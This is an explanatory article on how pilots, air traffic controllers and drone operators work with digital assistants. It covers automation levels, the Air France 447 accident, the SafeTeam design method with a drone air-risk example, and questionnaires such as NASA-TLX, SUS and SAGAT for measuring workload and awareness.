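# Measuring and monitoring how pilots and air traffic controllers work with digital assistants

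## Digital assistants in aviation and the operator's changing role

Digital assistants in aviation are computer programs that inform, advise or act for an operator, usually a pilot or an air traffic controller and sometimes a person supervising drones. Many newer assistants use machine learning and get their behaviour from training data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. The idea of a digital assistant goes back at least to the 1990s. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) begins its review of such systems with CASSY, an experimental program from that decade that inferred a pilot's intentions and raised an alert when the pilot's actions did not fit the situation.

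An autopilot has no such model of the pilot. It uses fixed logic to hold the altitude or heading the crew selects. A fixed-rule warning only alerts the crew. The ground proximity warning system, for example, sounds when the aircraft's height and its rate of closure with the ground cross set limits, whether or not the pilot has already seen the terrain. Causse and colleagues say a digital assistant differs because it adapts its help to the state of both the operator and the aircraft. This is partly an aspiration. HARVIS, one of the assistants in their review, suggests a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) when flight parameters cross tolerance thresholds, much as an ordinary warning would.

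In the cockpit, the Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) compares a pilot's gaze with scanning patterns recorded from sixteen experienced airline pilots. If the pilot has not looked at the airspeed for an abnormally long time, a voice calls "check speed". APSARA is a prototype for remote towers, where controllers run an airfield from video. It combines the video with radio traffic to predict dangers such as wind shear or a runway intrusion, and highlights the location on the controller's screen. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) outlines a case in which one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a single drone's flight when the system raises an alert.

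The automation in everyday use in late 2026 is mostly older technology such as autopilots, flight management computers and proximity warnings. Assistants that learn from data or monitor the operator's state are largely prototypes. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed assistance to aircrew, to controllers and in drone operations among the uses "already being explored", but named no assistant in service. The recent cockpit systems that Causse and colleagues describe either remained designs or were tested in simulators with three to eight pilots. Boeing's auto-taxi system, which receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back and plans a route, is also experimental, according to the magazine Inside Unmanned Systems.

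### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how much a computer takes over from a human. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European research project on human factors (HF), reproduces it. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Above that it tells the human less and less, until at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

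A single number for the level of automation does not show which part of the work the computer does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues split work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ground proximity warning recommends a manoeuvre and leaves the flying to the pilot. An automatic ground collision avoidance system detects the same danger but takes control if the pilot does not respond. The SafeTeam Consortium cautions that all such scales describe a design well enough, but that a developer who sets out to "achieve" a given level may skip studying what users need.

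EASA built its own classification on those four stages.

| EASA level | What the system does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for a display |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the operator's direction | Full | Automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
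| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the operator's supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the operator can override it where safety requires | Limited, after an alert | Drone fleet with one supervisor |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no operator involved | Not applicable | – |

EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration, which mean much the same in ordinary English. A cooperating system helps the operator reach the operator's own goal. Its designers fix in advance which tasks it performs, and it reports back on what it does. In collaboration, the operator and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, so they have to communicate and share an understanding of the situation. EASA's example is a descent in which the system manages speed,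 with throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This arrangement works only while the pilot and the system agree on which of them controls what.

EASA gives each assistant one permanent level, based on the most it can do, even if it does less on most flights. The scheme is still changing. EASA's September paper includes a Level 0, for software that processes information without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to Level 3, with comments open until 12 August.

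Throughout Level 2, EASA requires that the operator be able to intervene in any decision or action of the system. A rule can give a pilot that authority, but whether the pilot is in a fit state to use it depends on how automation has changed the rest of the job. EASA concedes in the September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Why automation changes the job

Automation changes the operator's job. A pilot flying by hand plans, chooses a response, makes it and sees the result. When the automation is flying, the same pilot watches displays, works out what the machine is doing and why, and accepts or rejects it. This requires different skills and creates a new need for coordination. Designers have often assumed that a machine can take over a function without changing the remaining human work, an assumption Nadine Sarter and colleagues named the "substitution myth" in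 1997. Under a literal reading of Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, designers would likewise assign each function to whichever is stronger and expect the remaining human work to stay the same.

*Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations* (Puca and Guglieri, 2024) describes how airliner cockpits went from five people to three and then two, as equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. Some manufacturers are now considering a single pilot, which the Swiss bank UBS estimated would save 15 billion dollars worldwide. But two pilots normally share the roles of flying and monitoring, and a single pilot has no one to swap with. When researchers placed professional pilots from the same crew in separate locations, the pilots reported about the same workload, but losing non-verbal cues, which lists of functions do not include, meant they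 could misunderstand who was doing what.

Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on the operator. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Automation can lower both at once. This causes the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has mostly been watching loses the awareness and readiness needed to take over. According to the SafeTeam Consortium's summary of the research, operators in this position take longer to determine what has failed, decide whether they must step in and find the right action. Their manual skills also fade from lack of practice, yet they must still handle the hardest moments without the routine work that would have prepared them. Lisanne Bainbridge described such "ironies of automation" in 1983. In a flight simulator experiment, Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that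 pilots' sense of controlling their own actions weakened as the autopilot did more.

Automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or stops doing something the operator was counting on. Complacency develops more slowly, as the system is right so often that the operator checks it less than the risk warrants. The remedy is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its dependability in the current situation justifies. Operators who overrate the system miss cases that need intervention, and those who underrate it ignore good advice. Calibration is difficult because an instrument that has been excellent for ten years can still be wrong for half a minute.

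Despite these problems, ground proximity warnings have sharply reduced collisions with terrain, and autopilots have cut pilots' workload. People also rescue flights that machines cannot, as when a crew landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Resilience is the capacity of the operator, the assistant and their organisation together to absorb a disturbance and recover from it. A design that treats the human only as a source of error may reduce that capacity.

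### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation authority, the BEA, described the accident almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft had conventional automation, not a digital assistant in the sense above, but the crew ran into nearly every problem just described.

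At 2:10:05, in cruise at about 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and left its safe flight envelope inside the first minute. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft was stalled by the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and it stayed stalled until it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

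The crew noticed at once that they had lost the speed readings but never identified the stall, so their situation awareness failed more in understanding than in perception. According to BEA, the co-pilots' cooperation became chaotic when the autopilot's disconnection surprised them. Their training had not prepared them for this, as they had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and had no experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude. The accident is a clear example of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilots unexpectedly had to take over a task from the automation that they had hardly ever done themselves.

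The pilots seem to have trusted the stall warning too little and the flight director too much. The stall warning was correct and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Two brief activations just after the disconnection may have led them to doubt it, and BEA thinks the pilot flying may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer, had disappeared and come back, and was indicating a nose-up attitude of around 12.5 degrees. BEA considers it likely that this influenced the pilot. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never connected what they saw with that procedure. The stall warning also stopped deep in the stall, when the measured speeds became invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the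 nose and the readings recovered, so for a few seconds the correct action brought the warning back.

BEA is rightly cautious about what the pilots were thinking, since it had to infer this from recordings. The pilot flying may also have feared flying too fast, which would explain the nose-up inputs even if the pilot was not following the flight director. BEA leaves it to the courts to apportion blame. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

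### How an accurate assistant can make the team worse

The small trials so far suggest that more accurate readings alone would not solve these problems. Five professional pilots looked more at the instruments FETA monitored, as its designers intended. Their heading accuracy tended to improve in the harder landing scenarios, but in the easier ones their workload rose slightly and they held their speed slightly less well. The sample is too small to prove much, but these drawbacks are plausible because a reminder takes attention even when it is correct, and a spoken one can overlap with a call from air traffic control. In a trial with seven pilots, HARVIS improved the accuracy and timing of go-around decisions but did not reduce overall workload, and its developers still flagged complacency as a risk.

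A hypothetical example shows how complacency can cancel out the benefit of an assistant. Suppose that out of every 1,000 dangerous deviations, a pilot alone misses 20 and an assistant misses 50, and that the pilot acts on every correct alert. If the pilot keeps checking as carefully as before, and the assistant's misses are no harder to spot than other deviations, the pilot overlooks 2% of those 50. The team then misses one deviation in 1,000, a twentyfold improvement over the pilot alone. But a pilot who comes to rely on the alerts will check less. If the pilot overlooks more than 40% of the deviations the assistant misses, the team misses more than 20 in 1,000, which is worse than the pilot alone.

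Researchers can get the 50 by testing the software alone and the 20 by testing unaided pilots. To measure the share that pilots overlook once they have an assistant, they must watch the two work together, in a simulator or in service, and use questionnaires and other instruments to capture what the flight data leave out.

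## The SafeTeam method for designing cooperation

Developers decide how to divide tasks between a digital assistant and its operator before the two can work together in a simulator. SafeTeam, a European research project that started in July 2022, developed a method for examining that decision while the assistant is still an idea. The Swedish research institute RISE led the human factors work, and the partners included the Spanish aviation safety agency and the airline Pegasus. According to *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS, the method is for researchers and engineers with little or no experience of human factors.

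The SafeTeam Consortium hoped to give such people 80% of the benefit of an expert analysis for 20% of the effort, and it advises organisations that have specialists to use fuller methods. The method covers who does what and in what order. It does not cover screen design, and it leaves most technical and organisational safety to other assessments. It suits changes to an existing system better than entirely new ones.

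### Ideas behind the method

Designers still often divide work between people and machines with Fitts's list. The list has eleven statements, including that people are better at improvising and machines are better at repeating a routine. Fitts meant it as a guide rather than a rule. It is short and covers both physical and mental work. The SafeTeam Consortium credits methods of this kind with improving both performance and situation awareness.

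Critics say the list encourages the substitution myth, and Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that it treats the strengths of people and machines as fixed. William Rouse recalled in 1994 that frustration with such lists had led people to ask why a task should always belong to one performer when either could do it acceptably. Some later systems therefore reallocate tasks as the situation changes. The list also leaves out cooperation. A computer can count aircraft in millions of position reports far faster than a person can, so the counting goes to the computer, but the person must still find out where the count is wrong.

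Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four types of automation, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, which let a designer automate one part of a task and leave the rest. In their procedure, the designer picks a task, a type and a level of automation, then checks the result first against workload, situation awareness and similar measures and then against reliability and cost. If it fails, the designer starts again. The Consortium objects that designers who work this way may discover harm to the human's work only after they have paid for a design. It keeps the four types but uses them to label tasks.

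Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in papers between 2011 and 2014, begins with what the human and the machine need from each other. Johnson and colleagues look at how well a machine can do a task and how much authority it has over that task. People tend to over-trust a machine with much authority and little ability, and to under-use one with much ability and little authority. A machine with plenty of both tends to become opaque, so the people around it cannot adjust their own work to what it is doing.

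Johnson and colleagues therefore have the designer work out requirements for observability, predictability and directability wherever one side's task depends on the other's. Observability means each side can see the relevant state of the other. Predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do, and directability means each can influence what the other does. This analysis takes time and money. It can also go out of date, because when new technology frees up an operator's capacity, organisations tend to fill it with more work.

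Observability and predictability depend on what the assistant displays. Jessie Chen and colleagues sorted this information into three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The first level shows the operator the system's current actions and goals. The second adds the reasons, including the constraints behind a plan. The third adds the predicted outcome, the plan's likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. In a 2016 experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles, Joseph Mercado and colleagues found that operators performed better, and took no longer, when they had more of this information.

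However, *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) cites two later experiments with the same three levels in which greater transparency did not necessarily lead to better outcomes. It also cites a study in which people put more trust in systems they found easy to understand, and that trust is useful only if the systems are right.

### The three phases

In the first phase, the designer models how people do the work now, using interviews, observation and workshops. The Consortium recommends semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but can follow up on anything unexpected. The designer uses this material to draw a hierarchical task analysis, a tree with the overall goal at the top and progressively smaller tasks beneath it. Any task that branches must have at least two subtasks. Colours show who performs each task,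 and short notes called plans give the order or the conditions, such as "do 1, then 2 or 3". The designer also labels each task at the bottom of the tree with one of the four types.

The tasks in a tree like this could be split almost indefinitely. One common rule is to stop splitting a task once the probability of failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences is acceptably low, although designers can only estimate both. The Consortium limits the tree to four or five levels to keep it readable.

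In the second phase, the designer copies the tree and changes it to fit the proposed assistant, preferably with future operators in the room. Some tasks change hands, some disappear and new ones appear. The Consortium offers seven principles for this step, which it calls suggestions rather than truths:

1. The human and the assistant should share a common goal. The designer defines that goal and each side's own goals, and provides a way to resolve conflicts between them.
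2. Each side should share its status and intentions and be able to interpret the other's. The assistant reports what it is doing and why, and highlights any change in what it can do.
3. The assistant should be directable. The operator can guide it, and the designer considers whether the operator should also be able to override it. Built-in limits keep it from unsafe actions.
4. The design should support shared situation awareness, so that both sides work from compatible pictures of what is happening and what comes next. The operator needs a way to look up more than the assistant volunteers.
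5. Mental workload should be neither too high nor too low. Too much work tires people and too little lets their attention drift, and interruptions also add to the load.
6. The system should foster mutual trust. Reliability, understandable output and few false alarms all help, but the aim is calibrated trust, not the most trust possible.
7. Both sides should comply with shared ethical standards. The designer states the standards and arranges for someone to monitor compliance.

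The designer also considers side effects. For instance, a tedious task may have kept the operator aware of the situation, and that benefit disappears when the assistant takes over the task. Once the allocation is settled, the designer moves the affected tasks from the bottom of the tree into a table. Its columns show each task's type, whether it is new or has been reassigned, the tools it requires, and the other tasks it depends on or affects.

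In the third phase, a group with mixed backgrounds adds a column for risks and another for design changes that could reduce them. The Consortium supplies a list of questions for each type of task. For acquiring information, the group asks when the data might be incomplete or out of date. For analysis, it asks what could make the results ambiguous. For decisions, the questions include how the assistant conveys its uncertainty and what happens if the operator disagrees with it. For actions, they cover delays and recovery from errors. If no design change can deal with a risk, the group goes back to the second phase and allocates the task differently.

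### One task from a drone flight

SafeTeam's *Drone Risk Assessment Digital Assistant* (2025) describes an assistant for planning drone flights, particularly those beyond the pilot's line of sight. European rules place many such flights in a medium-risk category. Flights in this category require a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) unless a standard scenario or a predefined assessment covers them, according to *SORA risk assessment*, a guide from Traficom, the Finnish transport authority. The assistant deals with one part of SORA, the risk of hitting another aircraft.

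SafeTeam's example is a drone that inspects the high-speed railway between Marseille and Avignon. The document contains no task tree or risk table, but it describes the steps in enough detail to draw them. The tree and table below illustrate the method and are not SafeTeam's own analysis.

At present the operator reads an airspace map and works through a decision tree. Most of the railway route counts as medium risk because it lies in controlled airspace, while the stretches near airports count as high risk. An operator who can show from traffic data that the airspace is less busy than expected for its category may apply for a lower risk class, and could then use a cheaper drone. This example applies the method to the task of judging how busy the airspace is. In the first-phase tree, this task falls under "assess the air risk", is assigned to the operator, and is classed as information analysis.

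In the second phase it passes to the assistant:

- 1 Define the route (operator)
- 2 Assess the air risk
  - 2.1 Collect traffic records (assistant)
  - 2.2 Judge how busy each part of the route is (assistant, previously the operator)
  - 2.3 Calculate the collision risk and compare it with the limit (assistant)
  - 2.4 Check that the result is credible (operator, new task)
- 3 Accept the route or choose one of the assistant's alternatives (operator)
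- 4 Apply to the aviation authority (operator)

The assistant divides the area around the route into cells with a radius of 612 metres. It colours each cell according to how many aircraft fly over it, from green through orange to red. The operator gains a task, 2.4, that did not exist when there was no calculation to check. After the third phase, the table entry for task 2.2 could look like this:

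| Column | Entry for task 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Type | Information analysis |
| Status | New agent: assistant instead of operator |
| Tools | Records of aircraft positions, air risk map |
| Depends on | 2.1 |
| Affects | 2.3, 2.4, 3 |
| Risk 1 | A busy cell looks empty because receivers miss the traffic |
| Design change 1 | Separate colour for "unknown"; limit on the share of unknown cells |
| Risk 2 | Traffic on the day differs from the records |
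| Design change 2 | Live traffic monitoring, with an alert to the drone's pilot |

Risk 1 arises because the records come from radio signals that ground stations receive from aircraft. If no station covers an area, or the light aircraft there carry no suitable transmitter, the count will be too low. SafeTeam treats fewer than 5 aircraft in 500 hours as suspiciously few, so the assistant colours such a cell blue for "unknown" instead of green for "low risk". SafeTeam also suggests rejecting routes with too many blue cells, and uses 25% as the limit in its tests. This follows the principles on sharing status and on trust, because the operator can see where the assistant has too little data.

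The solution is incomplete. SafeTeam's test routes have 35 cells each, so a route could pass even if the amount of traffic is unknown in eight of them. Cells also turn blue at night because few aircraft are actually flying. A map of receiver coverage would help the operator tell whether a cell has little traffic or is simply not being observed.

The aviation authority also has to understand the result. French drone operators and their authority tried a related tool for risks on the ground, and sharing it seemed to help their discussions. However, they stressed that such tools must come with clear explanations of their data and assumptions.

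### Testing the drone assistant

To judge a whole route, the assistant estimates the probability of a mid-air collision per hour. It multiplies the number of aircraft that fly over the route's cells each hour, N, by four other factors. With SafeTeam's rounded values, the calculation is:

N × 0.01 (the drone is in the cell) × 0.01 (the aircraft is below 120 metres, where the drone flies) × 0.1 (avoidance fails) × 0.01 (a near miss becomes a collision) = N × 10⁻⁷

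The limit is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one in ten million hours. A route meets this limit if fewer than about one aircraft an hour flies over it.

SafeTeam ran the calculation on 16 days of traffic around Marseille in June 2022, with more than 6,000 flights. The railway route had 2.8 aircraft an hour and came out at twice the limit (the detailed calculation uses slightly lower factors). Moving the route sideways around the busier cells reduced this only to 1.5 times the limit and would take the drone away from the track it is supposed to photograph. Halving the number of daily flights would meet the limit but might not make commercial sense. SafeTeam also tried 36 north-south routes. Seventeen met the limit, but 5 of those had too many blue cells, leaving 12 acceptable routes.

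These tests show that the assistant can produce a usable map and sort routes by risk, but not that its collision probabilities are correct. During the 16 days, the receivers picked up no aircraft below 120 metres directly over the planned route. The team therefore counted aircraft up to 1,000 metres and multiplied the counts by the share that might be flying below 120 metres. It based these shares on Danish data, using 5% for helicopters, 1% for gliders and 0.1% for fixed-wing aircraft. Any error in the shares causes a proportional error in the result. SafeTeam says it still has to justify these assumptions to the experts who write drone rules.

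The tests also involved no operators. SafeTeam planned to run experiments next on how users rate the explanations and how much they trust the assistant. CORDIS lists a separate validation report.

### Teammate or tool?

Under the first principle, an assistant should ideally be able to reason about a shared goal and modify its own goals to fit. The drone assistant does neither, and designers disagree about whether aviation assistants should.

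*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation*, a paper from the European project HAIKU, describes future assistants that would carry out their own tasks, negotiate with the crew and reconsider their goals as part of the team. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2022), in *Characteristics of Human-Autonomy Teaming for Future Aerospace Operations*, compared two case studies and derived 39 requirements for such teams. The main argument for treating assistants as teammates is that an operator has to coordinate with any assistant that acts on its own, whether or not its designers call it a teammate, and designers who think of it as one are more likely to plan for that coordination. A teammate could also notice that the operator is overloaded and offer to take over a task.

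The case for a tool came up in a workshop held by JARVIS, another European project, which is developing assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Twenty people working on these assistants spent 25 minutes listing their difficulties, and Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues sorted the 103 statements into 13 topics. Human-centred design came up most often, with 15 mentions, mainly because participants were unsure how to present information without overwhelming the user. Trust was next, with 11 mentions. One participant asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" The participants described their current work as "a clever tool delivering information" and thought it was still several steps from being a teammate. They also wanted to know who would be responsible if the automation suddenly failed, a question that gets harder as an assistant gains authority. Van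 Droogenbroeck and colleagues think this caution is justifiable because the tasks are so critical.

The workshop provides only weak evidence about which approach works better. All the participants came from one project, and in the group discussions they competed to collect the most challenges, which favours long lists over important items. Two of the human factors experts who ran the session sorted the answers, and their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Participants also doubted that EASA's two kinds of teaming, cooperation and collaboration, were enough to describe what they were building, and the paper itself swaps the two labels in one passage.

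The case for treating assistants as tools is stronger for most of today's prototypes, since an air risk map, for example, does not need its own goals. But the operator still has to see, anticipate and direct what a tool does, and the second to sixth principles apply to the drone assistant as much as to a virtual co-pilot. Whether an assistant is treated as a tool matters more once it can take over tasks during a flight.

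### Does the method improve designs?

The SafeTeam Consortium reports no comparison of designs made with and without its method, and in 2023 it described the final version as "still untested". The teams behind two other SafeTeam assistants, one for landing approaches and one for en-route air traffic control, had tried earlier versions. Their difficulties led to additions such as the list of risk questions. This suggests that engineers can use the method, but these teams were helping to write it as they used it.

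SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (2025) reports a later simulator trial in which airline pilots worked with the landing-approach assistant. Its research questions concern the assistant's effect on factors such as awareness and workload. The trial had no rival design for comparison, so a good result could be due to the method, the prediction software or the advice pilots gave in earlier workshops.

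Other design methods have similar gaps. *The machine as a partner* presents PRODEC, a method that combines scenarios with simulator trials during development. The MOHICAN project used PRODEC for virtual assistants in fighter aircraft and to develop measures of performance and trust, but the paper describes the study as "essentially methodological".

In its sample table for the landing-approach assistant, the Consortium correctly identifies false predictions as a risk, since a false alarm could cause an unnecessary go-around and a missed warning could make a dangerous approach seem safe. But the entry for how to address this risk is "To be decided". For complacency, the Consortium proposes recurrent pilot training, which does not change the design. The method can help a team notice a problem early, but solving it still takes expertise that the intended users may not have.

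In a fair test, researchers would give several teams the same brief and have half of them use the method. The researchers could then compare the risks each team listed with the problems operators ran into in a simulator, provided they had agreed beforehand on how to measure those problems.

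## Choosing what to measure in a human-machine team

Researchers who test an operator and an assistant together learn only about the effects they choose to measure. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (June 2025) catalogues 32 measures for people who have to make this choice but are not human factors specialists.

The catalogue sorts the measures into three groups. Quality of cooperation covers how well the operator and the assistant work together, including task times, communication and fluency. Attitude to the assistant covers trust, usability and acceptance. State of the operator covers workload, situation awareness, vigilance and the sense of being in control.

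The groups are not sharply separated. SafeTeam lists response time under both state and attitude. It lists the task completion rate only under attitude, although an operator may fail to finish a task for unrelated reasons. The groups are most useful for checking that a trial has not left out an entire aspect of the team. A developer who collects only trust and usability scores may learn that pilots like the assistant, but not whether they would notice if it failed.

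SafeTeam presents 32 measures that are not meant to be used all at once, and recommends starting from the risks the designers have already identified. If the main risk is complacency, for instance, researchers need to know how often operators check the assistant, and a satisfaction score will not help much.

### What makes a good measure

SafeTeam lists the properties to look for. The examples of failure here are illustrations.

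| Property | What it means | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The measure changes when the thing of interest changes | Pilots give the same workload rating to an easy and a hard approach |
| Selectivity | It changes only then | Heart rate rises because the pilot has had coffee |
| Diagnosticity | It separates different causes of a change | A single score rises, but time pressure and a confusing display would both raise it |
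| Range | It works at the levels that matter | A scale separates busy from overloaded operators but not bored from comfortable ones |
| Transferability | It works across tasks | Counting radio calls suits controllers but not someone supervising drones |
| Time resolution | It can cover short periods | One rating after a flight hides a 30-second peak |
| Intrusiveness | It should not disturb the task | A question every minute interrupts the landing |
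| Acceptability | Operators consider it valid and useful | Pilots tick boxes without reading them |

The choice of measures also depends on practical requirements such as equipment, software and training. No single measure does well on every criterion, so SafeTeam looks for measures that can be combined to offset each other's weaknesses.

SafeTeam puts low intrusiveness, practicality and acceptability first for non-specialists working outside a laboratory. One reason is the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied, so results from a cockpit full of sensors may not hold in service. But these priorities favour questionnaires. Of the 32 measures, 22 are self-reports, which generally have poor time resolution and often depend on memory. Seven are based on what operators do, two use eye tracking, and one is a quiz given while a simulation is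 paused.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. NASA's manual defines six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the operator felt.
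- Performance: how successful the operator felt, and how satisfied with the result.
- Effort: how hard the operator had to work, mentally and physically, to reach that level of performance.
- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the operator felt.

The operator marks each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The performance scale runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so a high number is bad on all six scales. According to the manual, this order has confused some people. An operator who means to report a perfect performance but marks the wrong end adds nearly 17 points to a simple average of the scales.

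That simple average is the raw score. For the weighted score, the operator also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times the operator picks a scale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. A hypothetical pilot might answer as follows:

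| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 820 |

The raw score is 240 ÷ 6 = 40 and the weighted score is 820 ÷ 15, or about 55. The weighted score is higher because this pilot gave the heaviest weights to the scales with the highest ratings. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that the two scores often correlate closely but can differ greatly in particular cases. Comparing a raw score from one trial with a weighted score from another is therefore a mistake.

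The weights were meant to reduce differences between the scores of people who understand workload differently. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw versions. The raw score was more, less or equally sensitive, depending on the study, "so it seems you can take your pick". Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, criticise the weights because an operator who ranks the scales consistently always gives a third of the total weight to the top scale and none to the bottom one, whatever their real importance. They also cite an analysis by Thomas Nygren, who attributed the smaller differences between people to averaging several scales rather than to the weights. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers now commonly use the raw version.

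The raw score is probably good enough for a trial where the same pilots fly with and without an assistant. The six separate ratings are often more useful than either total. An assistant that takes over a manual task but needs constant checking could lower physical demand and raise mental demand by the same amount, leaving the raw score unchanged.

A score is also hard to interpret on its own. Hart knew of no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review in which the average score across 556 papers was 42, and another in which people who only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also cite evidence that equal differences in score do not represent equal differences in workload, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

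Experts disagree about how well the index works. Hart, one of its inventors, surveyed 550 studies and considered it reliably sensitive, but did not select the studies at random. Babaei and colleagues compared it with another workload questionnaire in a computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or detected the differences that mattered. Their experiment was not about aviation, but it is a reason not to rely on the index alone.

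The index normally gives one score for a whole task or segment. To follow workload as it changes, researchers can use Instantaneous Self-Assessment, in which operators rate their workload from 1 to 5 every two to five minutes. This catches peaks that a later rating might average out, but it interrupts the operator and does not show what caused the peak. Researchers can also replay a video of the task, pausing it to collect ratings. In two of NASA's simulations, the replay ratings agreed closely with ratings given during the task.

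### Usability

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, which operators rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. The researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies the total by 2.5.

Suppose a controller answers 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 4, 2. The odd-numbered answers contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 15, and the even-numbered ones 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 15. The score is 30 × 2.5 = 75 out of 100. A score of 75 does not mean that the controller could use 75% of the functions or that 75% of controllers would approve. Someone who answers "strongly agree" to all ten statements gets 50, because the positive and negative statements cancel out.

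SafeTeam recommends giving operators the System Usability Scale (SUS) before any debriefing, so that the discussion does not influence their answers. The SUS is quick and needs little expertise. But it measures how easy a system seems to use and learn, so an assistant that gives wrong advice through a clear display could still score well.

### Situation awareness

The simplest way to measure situation awareness is to ask operators to rate their own, usually after the task. The best-known questionnaire for this is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But operators cannot take into account what they failed to notice, so a pilot who has missed a descending aircraft may feel fully aware.

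The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know. The researcher pauses the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions with right and wrong answers. A controller might have to say which aircraft is at 35,000 feet (perception), which two are on conflicting routes (understanding) and which will leave the sector next (anticipation). Experts prepare the questions and decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

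The standard result is the percentage of correct answers to each question. Many researchers combine these percentages into one score, but that can hide a weakness in one area. A combined score for the crew of Air France 447 would have mixed good perception with poor understanding.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering 38 tools. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, though the reviews also raised concerns about its usability. Most studies that compared SART with questions asked during the task found no significant correlation, possibly because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Operators who did well by luck can also rate their awareness higher because they succeeded.

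SAGAT's pauses interrupt the task, and a question about altitude may prompt the operator to watch altitude more closely afterwards. The method also needs a simulator the researchers can fully control, and SafeTeam rates it as a time-consuming job for experts. This is a problem for a catalogue aimed at non-specialists, because the situation awareness tool with the best evidence is among the hardest to use. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on and times the operator's answers. It avoids the pause, but answering still takes attention away from the traffic.

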